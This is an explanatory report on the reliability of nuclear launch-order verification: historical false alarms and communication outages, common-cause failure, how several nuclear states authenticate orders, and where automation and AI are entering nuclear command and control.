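Those messages went to people on ordinary phones, whereas someone impersonating the president to the NMCC would first have to get onto a secure line and would then be asked for the code on the card. Voice cloning makes the most difference when the code is missing and people are tempted to improvise, as they might have been if Reagan had needed to give an order from the hospital. A convincing voice is no longer a good enough reason to go ahead without a code, though an officer still has good reason to stop if the voice sounds wrong or the caller can't answer a simple question.

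## Have separate channels ever failed together?

Separate channels have failed together before. In 1961 the headquarters of the US bomber force lost contact with its warning radars and with the air defense headquarters in Colorado at the same moment, because supposedly separate lines met at one point. In 1979 and 1980 a single warning center sent false reports of a Soviet attack to several command posts. In 2010 one faulty launch center disrupted communications with 50 missiles.

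Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail. An officer who tries to confirm a message on a second channel learns something only if the fault on the first channel hasn't affected the second.

### The backup paths

The United States can send a launch order from several places. The NMCC has an alternate inside Raven Rock Mountain in Pennsylvania, and STRATCOM has an operations center in Nebraska. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can serve as an airborne national command post for the president or the defense secretary. The smaller E-6B can carry a STRATCOM battle staff, launch Minuteman missiles by radio and relay orders to submarines.

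Several kinds of link connect these posts to the forces:

| Link | What it mainly reaches | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Landlines and buried cables | Command posts and missile launch centers | An attack or accident can cut a fixed route |
| Satellites | Command posts, aircraft, and submarines with an antenna at the surface | They need working satellites and ground stations |
| High frequency radio | Bombers beyond the horizon | It relies on the upper atmosphere, which solar storms and nuclear explosions can disturb |
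| Ultra high frequency radio | Missile fields and other aircraft, from an aircraft overhead | The aircraft has to be within line of sight |
| Very low frequency radio | Submarines some tens of feet under water | It is slow, and the submarine can't reply the same way |

Having several types of channel mainly helps with the "always" half of the always/never requirement, since an order needs only one working channel to get through. It helps less with the "never" half, because copies of an order that arrive by satellite, shore station and aircraft may all come from one command center.

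The military doesn't publish which links share a cable route, power supply or software, so outsiders can list the paths but can't tell how separate they are. In 1961, even the officers who depended on the lines didn't know how separate they were.

### Four minutes in 1961

Strategic Air Command (SAC) controlled US bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), published in the *Washington Star* in April 1962, revealed SAC's loss of contact one morning in late fall 1961, during the Berlin crisis. At about 5 a.m., lights on a signal board at SAC's underground headquarters in Omaha showed that something was wrong with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), two giant radar stations that watched for missiles coming over the Arctic.

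SAC's officers knew that a Soviet attack might begin by destroying those radars. They alerted their commander, General Thomas Power, and tried to check with Air Defense Command headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too.

Either an attack had begun or the equipment had failed, and both seemed unlikely. Intelligence agencies had reported no Soviet preparations for a strike, and duplicate circuits were supposed to make it impossible to lose contact with the radars and Colorado Springs at the same time. Missiles could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic, so Power didn't wait for an explanation. He telephoned an order for all the bombers on alert to taxi to their runways.

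The lines came back after just over four minutes, and the radars turned out to be undamaged. SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution. Twelve and a half minutes after Power's order, half of SAC's bombers were ready to take off. Fryklund stressed that even if they had taken off, they would have turned back unless they received a further order to proceed.

He attributed the outage to an apparent design mistake. The backup lines all met at one point, and the trouble occurred there. The Pentagon would not give the exact cause but said the lines no longer met anywhere.

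Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes two geographically separate routes for data from each of two radars. Data from the radar in Greenland could travel through 1,950 miles of undersea cable to Newfoundland and then overland through New York, Georgia and Texas, or by radio to Baffin Island and on through Labrador. Data from the Alaskan radar could take a route that roughly followed the Alaska Highway or one that used an undersea cable to Washington State. But all four routes ended at Colorado Springs, which passed the radar picture on to SAC.

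A single fault near Colorado Springs could therefore cut off both the radars and the headquarters. The two losses probably had this one cause, but the officers in Omaha saw them as two bad signs, each making the other look more serious.

Later accounts differ on what broke. Disaster-Wise (2014), a personal blog, dates the outage to November 24 and attributes it to a telephone technician's mistake that disabled a microwave link near Colorado Springs. *Threatening Coincidence*, a short account by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, attributes the outage to an AT&T switch in Colorado. Both explanations are compatible with Fryklund's single meeting point, and they may describe the same equipment.

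The accounts also differ on how SAC learned that there was no attack. The blog mentions short-wave radio, and the foundation claims that only a bomber's direct contact with a radar station averted a response. Fryklund mentions neither and says only that the lines came back. The foundation also counts three radar stations, although the one in England didn't start operating until 1963, so its version deserves less trust. Fryklund wrote much sooner after the event, but he seems to have relied on officials who were eager to show that the safeguards had worked.

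### What a shared cause does to the odds

A simple calculation shows why a meeting point matters so much. Suppose that each of three paths has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of order when someone needs it. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each path's failures come from a cause that disables every path at once. The chance of losing all three is then about

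0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 20,000.

That is 50,000 times more likely than the first answer, even though each path is as reliable as before. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause. The three paths could also fail at the same time from separate causes, but that is too unlikely to affect the result.

The model also shows how little extra paths can help:

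| Number of paths | Chance of losing all, if independent | Chance of losing all, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | About 1 in 20,000 |

A second path is well worth having, but the third and fourth add almost nothing. If the shared fraction stayed at 5 percent, making every path ten times more reliable would improve the odds only to 1 in 200,000. Getting close to 1 in a billion with the original three paths would require a shared fraction of about 1 in a million.

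The 5 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has published such a figure for nuclear communications. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every path, when many would disable only some, and that failures are random. In a war they wouldn't be random, because an enemy would look for the points where the paths meet.

Officers who are too confident that their channels are independent can mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose the chance of an enemy cutting SAC's lines at the moment they went dead was one in a million. An officer who believed the chance of an accident cutting every line was one in a billion would conclude that an attack was 1,000 times more likely than an accident. An officer who put the chance of an accident at 1 in 20,000 would conclude from the same outage that an accident was 50 times more likely than an attack.

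Equipment that shares no wiring can still fail together if one event disrupts all of it, as a solar storm did to SAC's communications and radars in May 1967. Delores Knipp, who studies space weather, told CBS News that the second of three bursts from the sun severely degraded the kind of radio SAC used to reach its aircraft. The third degraded the BMEWS radars. NORAD had issued a bulletin predicting a major geomagnetic storm, which provided an innocent explanation. Without it, the loss of radars and aircraft radio together would have looked much like the start of an attack.

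### Fifty missiles on one network

The 2010 failure happened on the network that connects Minuteman missiles to the crews who control them. On October 23, a control center at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost communication with 50 missiles, a full squadron, for nearly 45 minutes (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*).

Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, an Air Force spokesman, said that one launch center apparently "didn't wait to take its turn". It was transmitting in the wrong time slot, and the crews received information they couldn't verify. He gave this explanation three days after the event, while the Air Force was still investigating, so it is only a first suspicion.

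If he was right, the squadron's five launch centers were not fully independent. They are far apart so that no single explosion can destroy them all, and the voting system guards against a crew acting alone. Neither precaution helps when the centers take turns on a shared network and one of them transmits at the wrong time.

The Air Force had ways around the network. Officials said an airborne launch control center would have taken over if a real threat had arisen. Security teams went to all 50 sites with television cameras to find out whether the missiles were safe. This check was completely separate from the network, but it took several hours.

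### Test data on a live system

In 1961 and 2010, people lost information they needed. NORAD's failures in 1979 and 1980 were arguably more dangerous because its computers supplied false information that looked real.

On November 9, 1979, warning screens falsely showed a massive Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning didn't look like a local glitch, because SAC and the NMCC received it too. But their screens were repeating data from NORAD's computers, so their agreement with NORAD proved only that the links were working.

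The data came from a simulated attack used to test NORAD's computers. Newspapers reported at the time that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls this a distortion, because test software had "inexplicably" reached the regular warning display. According to the U.S. Space Force, the simulation was supposed to run on an off-line backup system.

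Investigators never established how the data crossed over. Lieutenant General James Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, wrote that four months of tests had not reproduced the failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, test data flowed into the live system for three minutes, and eight minutes after the data first appeared, NORAD judged that no attack was under way. A National Security Archive headline instead has NORAD concluding after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way. The headline is hard to reconcile with NORAD's briefing to Senator Gary Hart, in which officers said they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start.

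The briefing may have been a little generous to NORAD. According to a declassified memo in the National Security Archive's collection, the operations staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they properly began the procedures for a mass raid. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Eight minutes is also more than half the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine.

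The military could have prevented the accident. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request was turned down for lack of funds. After the accident, it got a test center outside the mountain, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. As in the 1971 broadcast alert, testing had not been kept separate enough from the live system.

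### A chip that turned zeros into twos

The false reports of June 1980 started with a failed 46-cent chip. Senators Hart and Goldwater visited the command posts and then reconstructed the events in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip was in a device that assembled the messages after NORAD's computers had finished their analysis. When the chip failed, it randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, so "000" could become "002" or "200".

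At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The posts had very different pictures:

| Command post | What NORAD's messages or displays showed | What the sensors showed |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | Two submarine missiles, then more, then none, and later land-based missiles | No launches |
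| NMCC | Submarine missiles, some time after SAC's first warning | No launches |
| NORAD | No attack, and no view of the messages it was sending out | No launches |

SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Officers at all the posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and the numbers differed from post to post.

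SAC's telephone call was a proper call-back, and it worked because the fault didn't affect NORAD's own displays. The same call in November 1979 would have been much less useful, because NORAD's officers had the false attack on their screens too. The 1979 data also came from a realistic simulation, so the pattern would have raised less suspicion. Checking the sensors directly was the one test that worked both times. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the officers who assessed the threat reviewed the raw sensor data in 1980, as they had the previous November, and found no missiles.

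The response was hard to stop even after everyone knew the alarm was false. The NMCC's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, a telephone meeting of senior officers, partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack. Under standard procedure, the conference also caused the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff. It took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

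On June 6, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings reappeared. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day, describes the information as almost identical to that of June 3. Some bomber crews started their engines again.

Even so, the evidence that the chip caused the failure isn't perfect. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. The National Security Archive suggests that NORAD did reproduce the failure on June 6 but not in later attempts. An engineering study concluded, probably correctly, that the chip was the cause. But the message format contributed just as much, because a random error could not have looked like an attack if the messages had been ordinary line tests.

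#### What NORAD changed

NORAD changed the format so that line tests no longer resembled warnings. It also installed a display of its outgoing messages and added software to check that each message still matched its source data. A check calculated after the chip had altered the numbers would have confirmed the wrong numbers, just as a valid authenticator can accompany a mistaken order. SAC's duty officers had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, they first had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data.

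Some shared weaknesses took longer to fix. NORAD's communications system had two computers, one handling live data while the other stood by. The spare could take over if the first machine broke down, but a power failure could stop both. GAO reported in 1981 that the complex urgently needed an uninterruptible power supply. GAO (1985) testified that the complex would not have one until November of that year.

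#### How close was it?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. They argued that starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution and that people had recognized the error before doing anything irreversible. The sequence of events supports them, since no one convened a missile attack conference, the stage that would have brought in the president.

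The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the outcome might have been worse if the false alert had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, according to the National Security Archive's summary. Such a coincidence was plausible. On March 15, 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared at first to threaten the United States. If both events had happened on the same night, the sensors would have detected real launches while NORAD's messages reported an attack.

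The senators worried about the "always" half. They described "an air of confusion" after the officers decided that the data were false, and wondered whether the same people could have recognized a real attack that followed a burst of bad data.

They also recommended keeping the command that decides whether an attack is under way separate from the one that responds. They found little formal study of the question, but nobody they asked disagreed. SAC could question NORAD's report in 1980 partly because the two were different organizations with different displays.

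### Two kinds of sensor

The military looks for agreement between infrared satellites and radars, an approach specialists call dual phenomenology, because what causes a false reading in one rarely causes a false reading in the other. The satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, while radars bounce radio waves off a solid object.

Radars and infrared satellites have each produced their own false alarms. In October 1960 the BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon and triggered the highest alarm level. Air Defense Command's history also lists false alarms from vehicles near the radar reflectors and from satellite fragments. In October 1979 a radar on the west coast mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile launch. An infrared satellite would not have detected a launch in any of these cases. The satellites have different problems, because other events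 in the atmosphere and on the ground can resemble a rocket's heat.

Such ambiguities were common. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 more in the first half of 1980, held to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America. Nearly all ended without escalation.

In the beta-factor model, using sensors that work on two different physical principles reduces the fraction of failures they share. Adding a second radar of the same type next to the first would do little to reduce false alarms, because both would detect the moon.

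But the data also have to travel separately. In 1980 the satellites and the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four major command posts. The other sensors, including BMEWS, reported only to NORAD in Colorado, which analyzed the data and passed on the results. SAC therefore received the satellite evidence of an attack by land-based missiles directly, but the radar evidence that was supposed to confirm it came through Colorado, as it had in 1961.

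Newer missiles may weaken the cross-check. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an aerospace think tank, warns that current systems can't track hypersonic missiles that maneuver in flight. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) adds that the curvature of the Earth would hide many advanced missiles from ground radars until late in their flight. Both organizations were arguing for new sensors in space, so they had a reason to emphasize the radars' limits, but a missile that flies low does stay below a radar's horizon for longer.

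In June 1980, the radars' failure to detect anything was good evidence that there was no attack. But if the radars couldn't detect a missile until its last few minutes of flight, detecting nothing before then would be compatible with a real attack, and an officer would have to rely mostly on the satellites.

More satellites would help track such missiles, but if they all detect heat, they don't replace the second physical principle. They may also share equipment on the ground. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*, a single new ground system will serve both today's infrared satellites and the next generation. Unless that system has backups of a different design, one software error in it could affect the warnings from both.

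## How do other nuclear states verify an order?

Most other nuclear states verify an order much as the United States does, by having pairs of officers compare codes in the message with codes they already hold. A second check matters most when it doesn't pass through the sender's channel. France has the clearest example of such a check, and the Soviet Union seems to have had one too. None of the main public accounts describes a crew calling back to confirm the order before it launches, and the British system rules this out.

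Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, compared all nine nuclear states and found that every one except North Korea claims to require two people at certain points. This "two-man rule" can mean different things. Two officers may have to turn keys together. An official may have to verify the order alongside the person giving it, sometimes reporting up a separate line. Or the launcher and the warhead may each need their own order, sent down separate chains of command. Unlike two officers turning keys, a verifying official or a second chain of command can catch a false order that carries a valid code, provided that the official or second chain learns of the decision independently.

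### Russia

Russian military doctrine gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. The president and the defense minister each have a Cheget, a briefcase that serves as a communications terminal, and the chief of the General Staff, the body that runs the armed forces, probably has one too. Lewis and Tertrais consider the Cheget neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch, because the General Staff holds the codes.

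Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that the Soviet system could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leaders first had to agree on a conference call and send a "preliminary command", which connected the circuits but launched nothing. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Only then would the leaders decide whether to order a launch.

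Explosions are very good confirmation of an attack, since a hacked terminal or a faulty warning computer can't produce them. But waiting for them means the country has to absorb the first strike. Soviet planners accepted this because they needed only a small part of the force to survive. Under the assumptions in one document, about 15 percent of mobile launchers would be left, enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

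*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book that Podvig edited, differs on this point and treats launching on warning as the main Soviet option. In that account, the leader could order a launch only after the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal, which required radar detection. To strike first, the leader and the defense minister would have had to tell the central command post to generate the signal manually, so the leader could not do it alone. This safeguard is unusual because it makes evidence of an attack a condition for sending the order, though a false alarm could still have satisfied it. The chapter notes that there is "almost no information" about Russian command and control, so Podvig's later account, which draws on Soviet documents and interviews, probably deserves more weight.

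Russian doctrine has said since 2020 that "reliable data" on a missile launch can justify nuclear use, so today's procedure may be different again. Podvig thinks this language may be meant partly to keep adversaries guessing, and expects that the basic procedure hasn't changed.

#### Who supplies the codes?

Valery Yarynich, whose 2003 book *C3* is a standard reference on the Soviet system, wrote that the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff prepare the authorization together. According to Blair's account, as reported by Lewis and Tertrais, before 1991 the president and the minister sent separate codes, which the chief of the General Staff combined with his own.

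Until at least the early 1990s, the General Staff and the commanders of the forces also had to send the units two different codes. A crew that needed both could have detected an order from only one headquarters. American crews can't do this if any one command center can supply the code that matches their sealed cards. But nobody has established whether the two Soviet codes traveled over separate links, or whether Russia kept the rule.

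The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, an older web page, says the General Staff could start a missile attack "with or without the permission of political authorities". Podvig writes that the preliminary command requires the national leadership's authorization. The two are hard to reconcile unless the page means that the General Staff was technically able to launch, and Podvig is describing the procedure it was supposed to follow.

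#### Orders and alarms that people doubted

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centers of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed. Podvig, who takes the story from Yarynich, writes that all the others recognized the order as a mistake, but he doesn't explain how. Because the order was to raise readiness, not to launch, the centers may have had no launch code to check. Their skepticism was fortunate, but it might also have led some of them to ignore a genuine alert that arrived just as unexpectedly.

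The best-known Soviet incident concerned a warning on September 26, 1983, when a computer reported that a satellite had detected several American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, looked for the launches in the satellite's visual picture, didn't find them and reported a false alarm. The picture came from the same satellite system, but it bypassed the software, which investigators later blamed for misreading the signal in difficult lighting. Petrov also reasoned that a real attack would involve more missiles.

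Podvig thinks the popular account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger. The alarm had apparently already reached the General Staff automatically, and he found no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on it. At most, the General Staff could have sent the preliminary command.

He is also skeptical of the story that President Boris Yeltsin activated his Cheget in January 1995, after a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. Yeltsin said he had used it, but no disinterested source who knows the system has confirmed this, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to him the next day.

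#### Perimeter

Perimeter is a backup system that sends launch commands by rocket. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, its rockets would transmit the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes while flying over the missile fields. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews. Perimeter therefore adds a separate route for an order without adding a separate check on it, and for those missiles it bypasses the crews, who might have noticed a mistake.

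Its safeguards are three conditions that had to be met before officers at a reserve command post could order a launch. The leadership had to have authorized them in advance, sensors had to have detected nuclear explosions on the country's territory, and the post had to have lost contact with the leaders and the General Staff. Lost contact alone would be poor evidence of an attack, as SAC's 1961 outage showed, so detecting explosions is the stronger test.

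Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that Perimeter, also called "Dead Hand", never operated in a mode that would launch missiles automatically, although The Moscow Times (2020) repeated reports that it would do so. Soviet designers considered such a mode, but the leadership didn't support it. In one version, someone would activate the system in a crisis, and the rockets would take off unless an order to stop arrived in time. As operated, the system still required a person to decide whether to launch, but how much freedom that person would have is unknown.

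### Britain

Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, one of which is always on patrol. Only the prime minister can order their use, but the means of launching them are kept on board. During a drill on HMS Vanguard in March 2025, the crew showed Keir Starmer, then prime minister, where they store the launch key, according to The Japan Times (2025).

Rear Admiral John Gower, who helped to manage the British system from 2008 to 2014, describes how a launch order would be sent in *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), which he limited to public information. The prime minister goes to a secure site, normally a bunker under the Ministry of Defence, and authenticates the message. Two officers there encode it using separate sets of cryptographic material. Pairs of operators handle it at every later stage, and it goes out over several radio paths at once. On the submarine, two officers other than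 the captain authenticate the message and decode it with matching sets of cryptographic material.

If Gower is right, the submarine's check confirms that the message was encoded in the room where the prime minister gave the order. Staff further along the chain could pass the message on but could not create a valid one. Lewis and Tertrais put the encoding later, after two officers at the Northwood military headquarters near London have authenticated the order. Someone at Northwood would then presumably hold the material needed to create an order, much as an American command center does. Gower's experience is a reason to prefer his version. In both versions, as in the United States, the crew can verify only that the message came from the people who encoded it, not that the leader gave the order.

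Two other officials, one civilian and one military, help the British prime minister authenticate an order. Former officials told Lewis and Tertrais that the chief of the defence staff does not also have to add a code, contradicting a suggestion by the historian Peter Hennessy. Closer cooperation with France does not add a second approval either. After the two countries agreed in July 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces more closely, a British minister told Parliament that control remained solely with the prime minister, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*.

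The submarine cannot ask for confirmation of an order. Gower explains that it would break radio silence only if it could no longer be relied on for its main role, so no step in the system can require a reply. In peacetime the missiles are at several days' notice to fire, which gives people ashore time to notice a mistake and send a correction.

#### The letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes a letter for the captain of each submarine to open if an attack has destroyed the government. Options have included retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the captain and placing the submarine under an ally's command. The government keeps each letter's contents secret, so an adversary can't count on escaping retaliation.

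A letter is easy to authenticate because the government can deliver it by hand before an emergency, without time pressure. The captain then has to verify that the government no longer exists. Gower describes a long, multi-step process for this but gives no details. The letter may also be years old by then, and its author could not have known who would attack or why.

This arrangement only works if the submarine can launch without help from shore. British missiles therefore have no permissive action links, and each submarine sails with everything it needs to fire. The Ministry of Defence has argued that such locks aren't needed because so many people have to act together. A British crew that accepted a false order would not need a code from shore to carry it out.

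### France

The French president gives an identifying code, which was six digits long in the late 1960s. The president carried the code on a small card until at least the 1980s, and may still do so. According to Lewis and Tertrais, the general who heads the president's personal military staff then authenticates the order by entering his own code. An impostor with only the president's card would therefore fail, as would the general acting alone.

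The order then goes to the forces, while a separate "security chain" verifies it. This chain ensures that only a legitimate authority can give an order and that the forces do exactly what the president decided. The second function is a check on meaning, which public accounts of American procedure don't include. In most cases the chain involves a special unit of the Gendarmerie, a police force with military status. The unit reports to the defense minister's office, not to the commanders carrying out the order.

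On paper this is the best answer to the problem of a valid code on a mistaken message, but it is less clear how it works in practice. If the gendarmes learn of the order from the same message as the forces, they would repeat any error in it. They also can't easily accompany a submarine captain at sea, where the captain and the executive officer verify the order together. France's last-resort radio network, which uses antennas held up by balloons, provides another way to deliver an order but no additional check on it.

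Much of this account relies on interviews that Tertrais and the journalist Jean Guisnel published in a 2016 book, so the two works shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### China

Chinese official texts identify who gives the order but do not explain how a missile crew would check it. A 2013 defense white paper states that the nuclear missile force acts on the orders of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and is chaired by Xi Jinping.

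The most specific description of how China verifies launch orders comes from a 2008 book by John Wilson Lewis and Xue Litai. They wrote that the General Staff used special codes and a multistep procedure to send and verify orders. Any step that broke the verification rules would automatically abort the launch, and several steps needed at least two officers. China has since reorganized its high command, so the details may be out of date. Cunningham's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People’s Republic of China* (2019) describes the automation of parts of the system, which could affect who or what performs these checks.

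China may also have used two chains of command. Gregory Kulacki, an analyst whom Lewis and Tertrais cite, believes that missiles and warheads are under different commands and that the top leadership sends a separate order to each. If so, a missile unit that received a forged order would still have no warhead for its missile. This protection would be weaker if one office wrote both orders, and it can't work on submarine patrols because the warheads have to be on the missiles before the submarine leaves port.

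The missile force also practices "skip echelon" command, in which a senior headquarters sends orders straight to launch units. This saves time and leaves fewer places where an order could be held up, but it also bypasses officers who might have questioned the order.

### India and Pakistan

In India, the prime minister makes the final decision. The national security adviser links the political leadership to the command that runs the nuclear forces, and Lewis and Tertrais think the adviser may authenticate the order. A former head of that command said that release requires dual authorization at every level.

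India used to have a stronger physical check, because civilian agencies kept the warheads until an order came. The military's 2017 doctrine indicates that the nuclear command now controls all the warheads and delivery systems. If so, someone sending a false order would no longer have to deceive a separate civilian organization.

Pakistan reportedly has both authenticators and enabling codes. Some sources describe one civilian code and one military code. These would provide a second check if different people held them, but the sources may be describing the same two functions in different words. A former official said that three people each hold part of the enabling code. This prevents any one of them from using it alone but doesn't help them judge whether an order is genuine.

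For Israel, Lewis and Tertrais found only a probable two-person rule and a journalist's 1991 claim that three leaders had to supply keys. For North Korea, they found no account of authentication.

The table summarizes the reported arrangements. "Separate confirmation" means a check beyond the codes in the order itself.

| State | Who holds the secrets | Routes for the order | Separate confirmation required? |
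|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | The General Staff, with leaders using their own terminals | Several channels, plus Perimeter's rockets | Normally nuclear explosions in the Soviet system; current rule uncertain |
| Britain | Officers with the prime minister, and officers on the submarine | Several radio paths; letters if no order can come | No |
| France | The president and the head of the president's military staff | A main network and a last-resort network | Yes, through the security chain |
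| China | The General Staff, as of 2008 | Number unknown | Possibly a separate order for warheads |
| India | Unknown; the national security adviser may authenticate | Number unknown, with backups | Unknown |
| Pakistan | Possibly separate civilian and military holders | Number unknown, separate from conventional forces' channels | Unknown |

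## Where are automation and AI entering the chain?

Automation entered US nuclear command in the 1950s through the computers that process warning data, and most public plans for AI still concern situation reporting. Computers also relay launch orders, but there are few official descriptions of that software, and even less is public about how much of an order a computer drafts. No public evidence shows one AI system reporting the situation, drafting orders and relaying them.

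People in this debate use "AI" broadly. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, counts both software that follows fixed rules and programs that learn patterns from data as AI. It says automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades, but much of what it describes is ordinary automation. Language models, which can write text and carry out long tasks, are much newer, and the evidence that anyone uses them in NC3 is weaker.

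### Situation reporting

The longest history is in early warning. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, starts with SAGE, an air defense network begun in the early 1950s, whose large computers processed radar data and helped guide interceptors. The BMEWS radars used automated signal processing to pick out possible missiles from cluttered returns, which people could not have done unaided. By the 1970s, infrared satellites were automatically distinguishing missile plumes from the background. Even the sensor data that officers checked during the 1980 false alarms had therefore presumably passed through some software first. (Peter Hays, a former Pentagon space policy adviser, is not the Peter Hayes who obtained the STRATCOM instruction.)

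According to Mishra and Reiner, missile warning still relies on rule-based software. It identifies a launch, calculates the trajectory and passes the result to people, who validate it. The software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Planners have historically preferred this because they can predict and verify what the software will do. It can still be wrong in a case its designers didn't foresee, as when the Greenland radar picked up the rising moon.

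Newer tools learn from data and combine more of it. NORAD's Pathfinder fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. That data used to stay in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner present Pathfinder as an aid to nuclear early warning, but they don't explain how its output reaches the officers who assess a missile attack. Hays says that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings, and that the military is exploring AI to tell real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight.

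AI may also change what leaders see. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects it to improve how warning information is "processed, verified and presented", but Hays warns that software that sorts and ranks information in a command center could bias decisions. He rates this a medium risk. He rates routine monitoring of sensors and communications links as low risk, and automated threat assessments as high risk when they use models nobody can inspect and drive a decision to launch on warning.

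Mishra and Reiner write that language tools "could be and often are applied" to diplomatic messages and intelligence reports to look for signs of rising tension, but they name no system, so it is hard to tell how much of this is current practice. Such use would matter because General Kehler's first response to an unexpected order would have been to look for a crisis that explained it, and these tools would help determine whether he thought there was one.

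Official language has changed quickly. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy promised new technology for displaying and analyzing data but did not mention AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". *STRATCOM*, Salem's report on the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, says that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, described the Pentagon as modernizing NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems at the same time. In that account, Correll did not quite announce that AI will go into NC3.

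### Relaying orders

Machines have carried launch orders for decades. The Air Force's Strategic Automated Command and Control System links command centers with the nuclear forces, and GAO reported in 2016 that the system still ran on a 1970s computer with eight-inch floppy disks. Sending one EAM over several radio and satellite links at once, as Hays describes, is simple and requires no AI.

In an October 2024 speech posted by STRATCOM, Cotton said the command and its partners were upgrading "legacy NC3 systems to modern IT infrastructure". He was describing the whole network, so the statement doesn't establish what will carry EAMs.

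Hays suggests AI could help keep the network running under attack. Software could detect jamming or an intrusion, reroute traffic and restore damaged links faster than people could. After a strike, it might find a path through equipment not normally used for launch orders. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, is developing autonomous programs to defend important networks. The Air Force has an AI-based battle management system for conventional war, but Hays says it is not formally part of nuclear operations.

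Hays rates automated rerouting as a medium risk because it might accidentally leave out people who should receive a message. If the software found a working path from the Pentagon to the missile fields but not to STRATCOM, the crews would receive their order, but STRATCOM's commander would lose even the slim chance of stopping it that Blair described. Hays calls such an accident a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority, because the people still connected end up with powers that nobody gave them.

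No public description of the modernization program specifies whether the military intends to use routing software that can read an EAM. If the message is encrypted, as Knight-Boyle reports, software without the key could delay or lose an order but could not write a convincing new one. Software that could decrypt messages to sort them would need much more trust.

### Drafting orders

The strike plans and codes exist before the president makes a decision, so writing an EAM is more like filling in a form than composing a text, and a simple program could do it.

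Public accounts don't establish whether a program drafts launch orders. Hays writes that the NMCC, working with STRATCOM, "formats, authenticates, and generates EAMs", which could mean that an officer types the message or that a program fills in its fields. Mishra and Reiner list current uses of AI in NC3, including monitoring, translation, maintenance and training, but not drafting launch orders. They say their list is incomplete, and such a use would almost certainly be secret, so its absence from the list is only weak evidence that AI isn't used this way.

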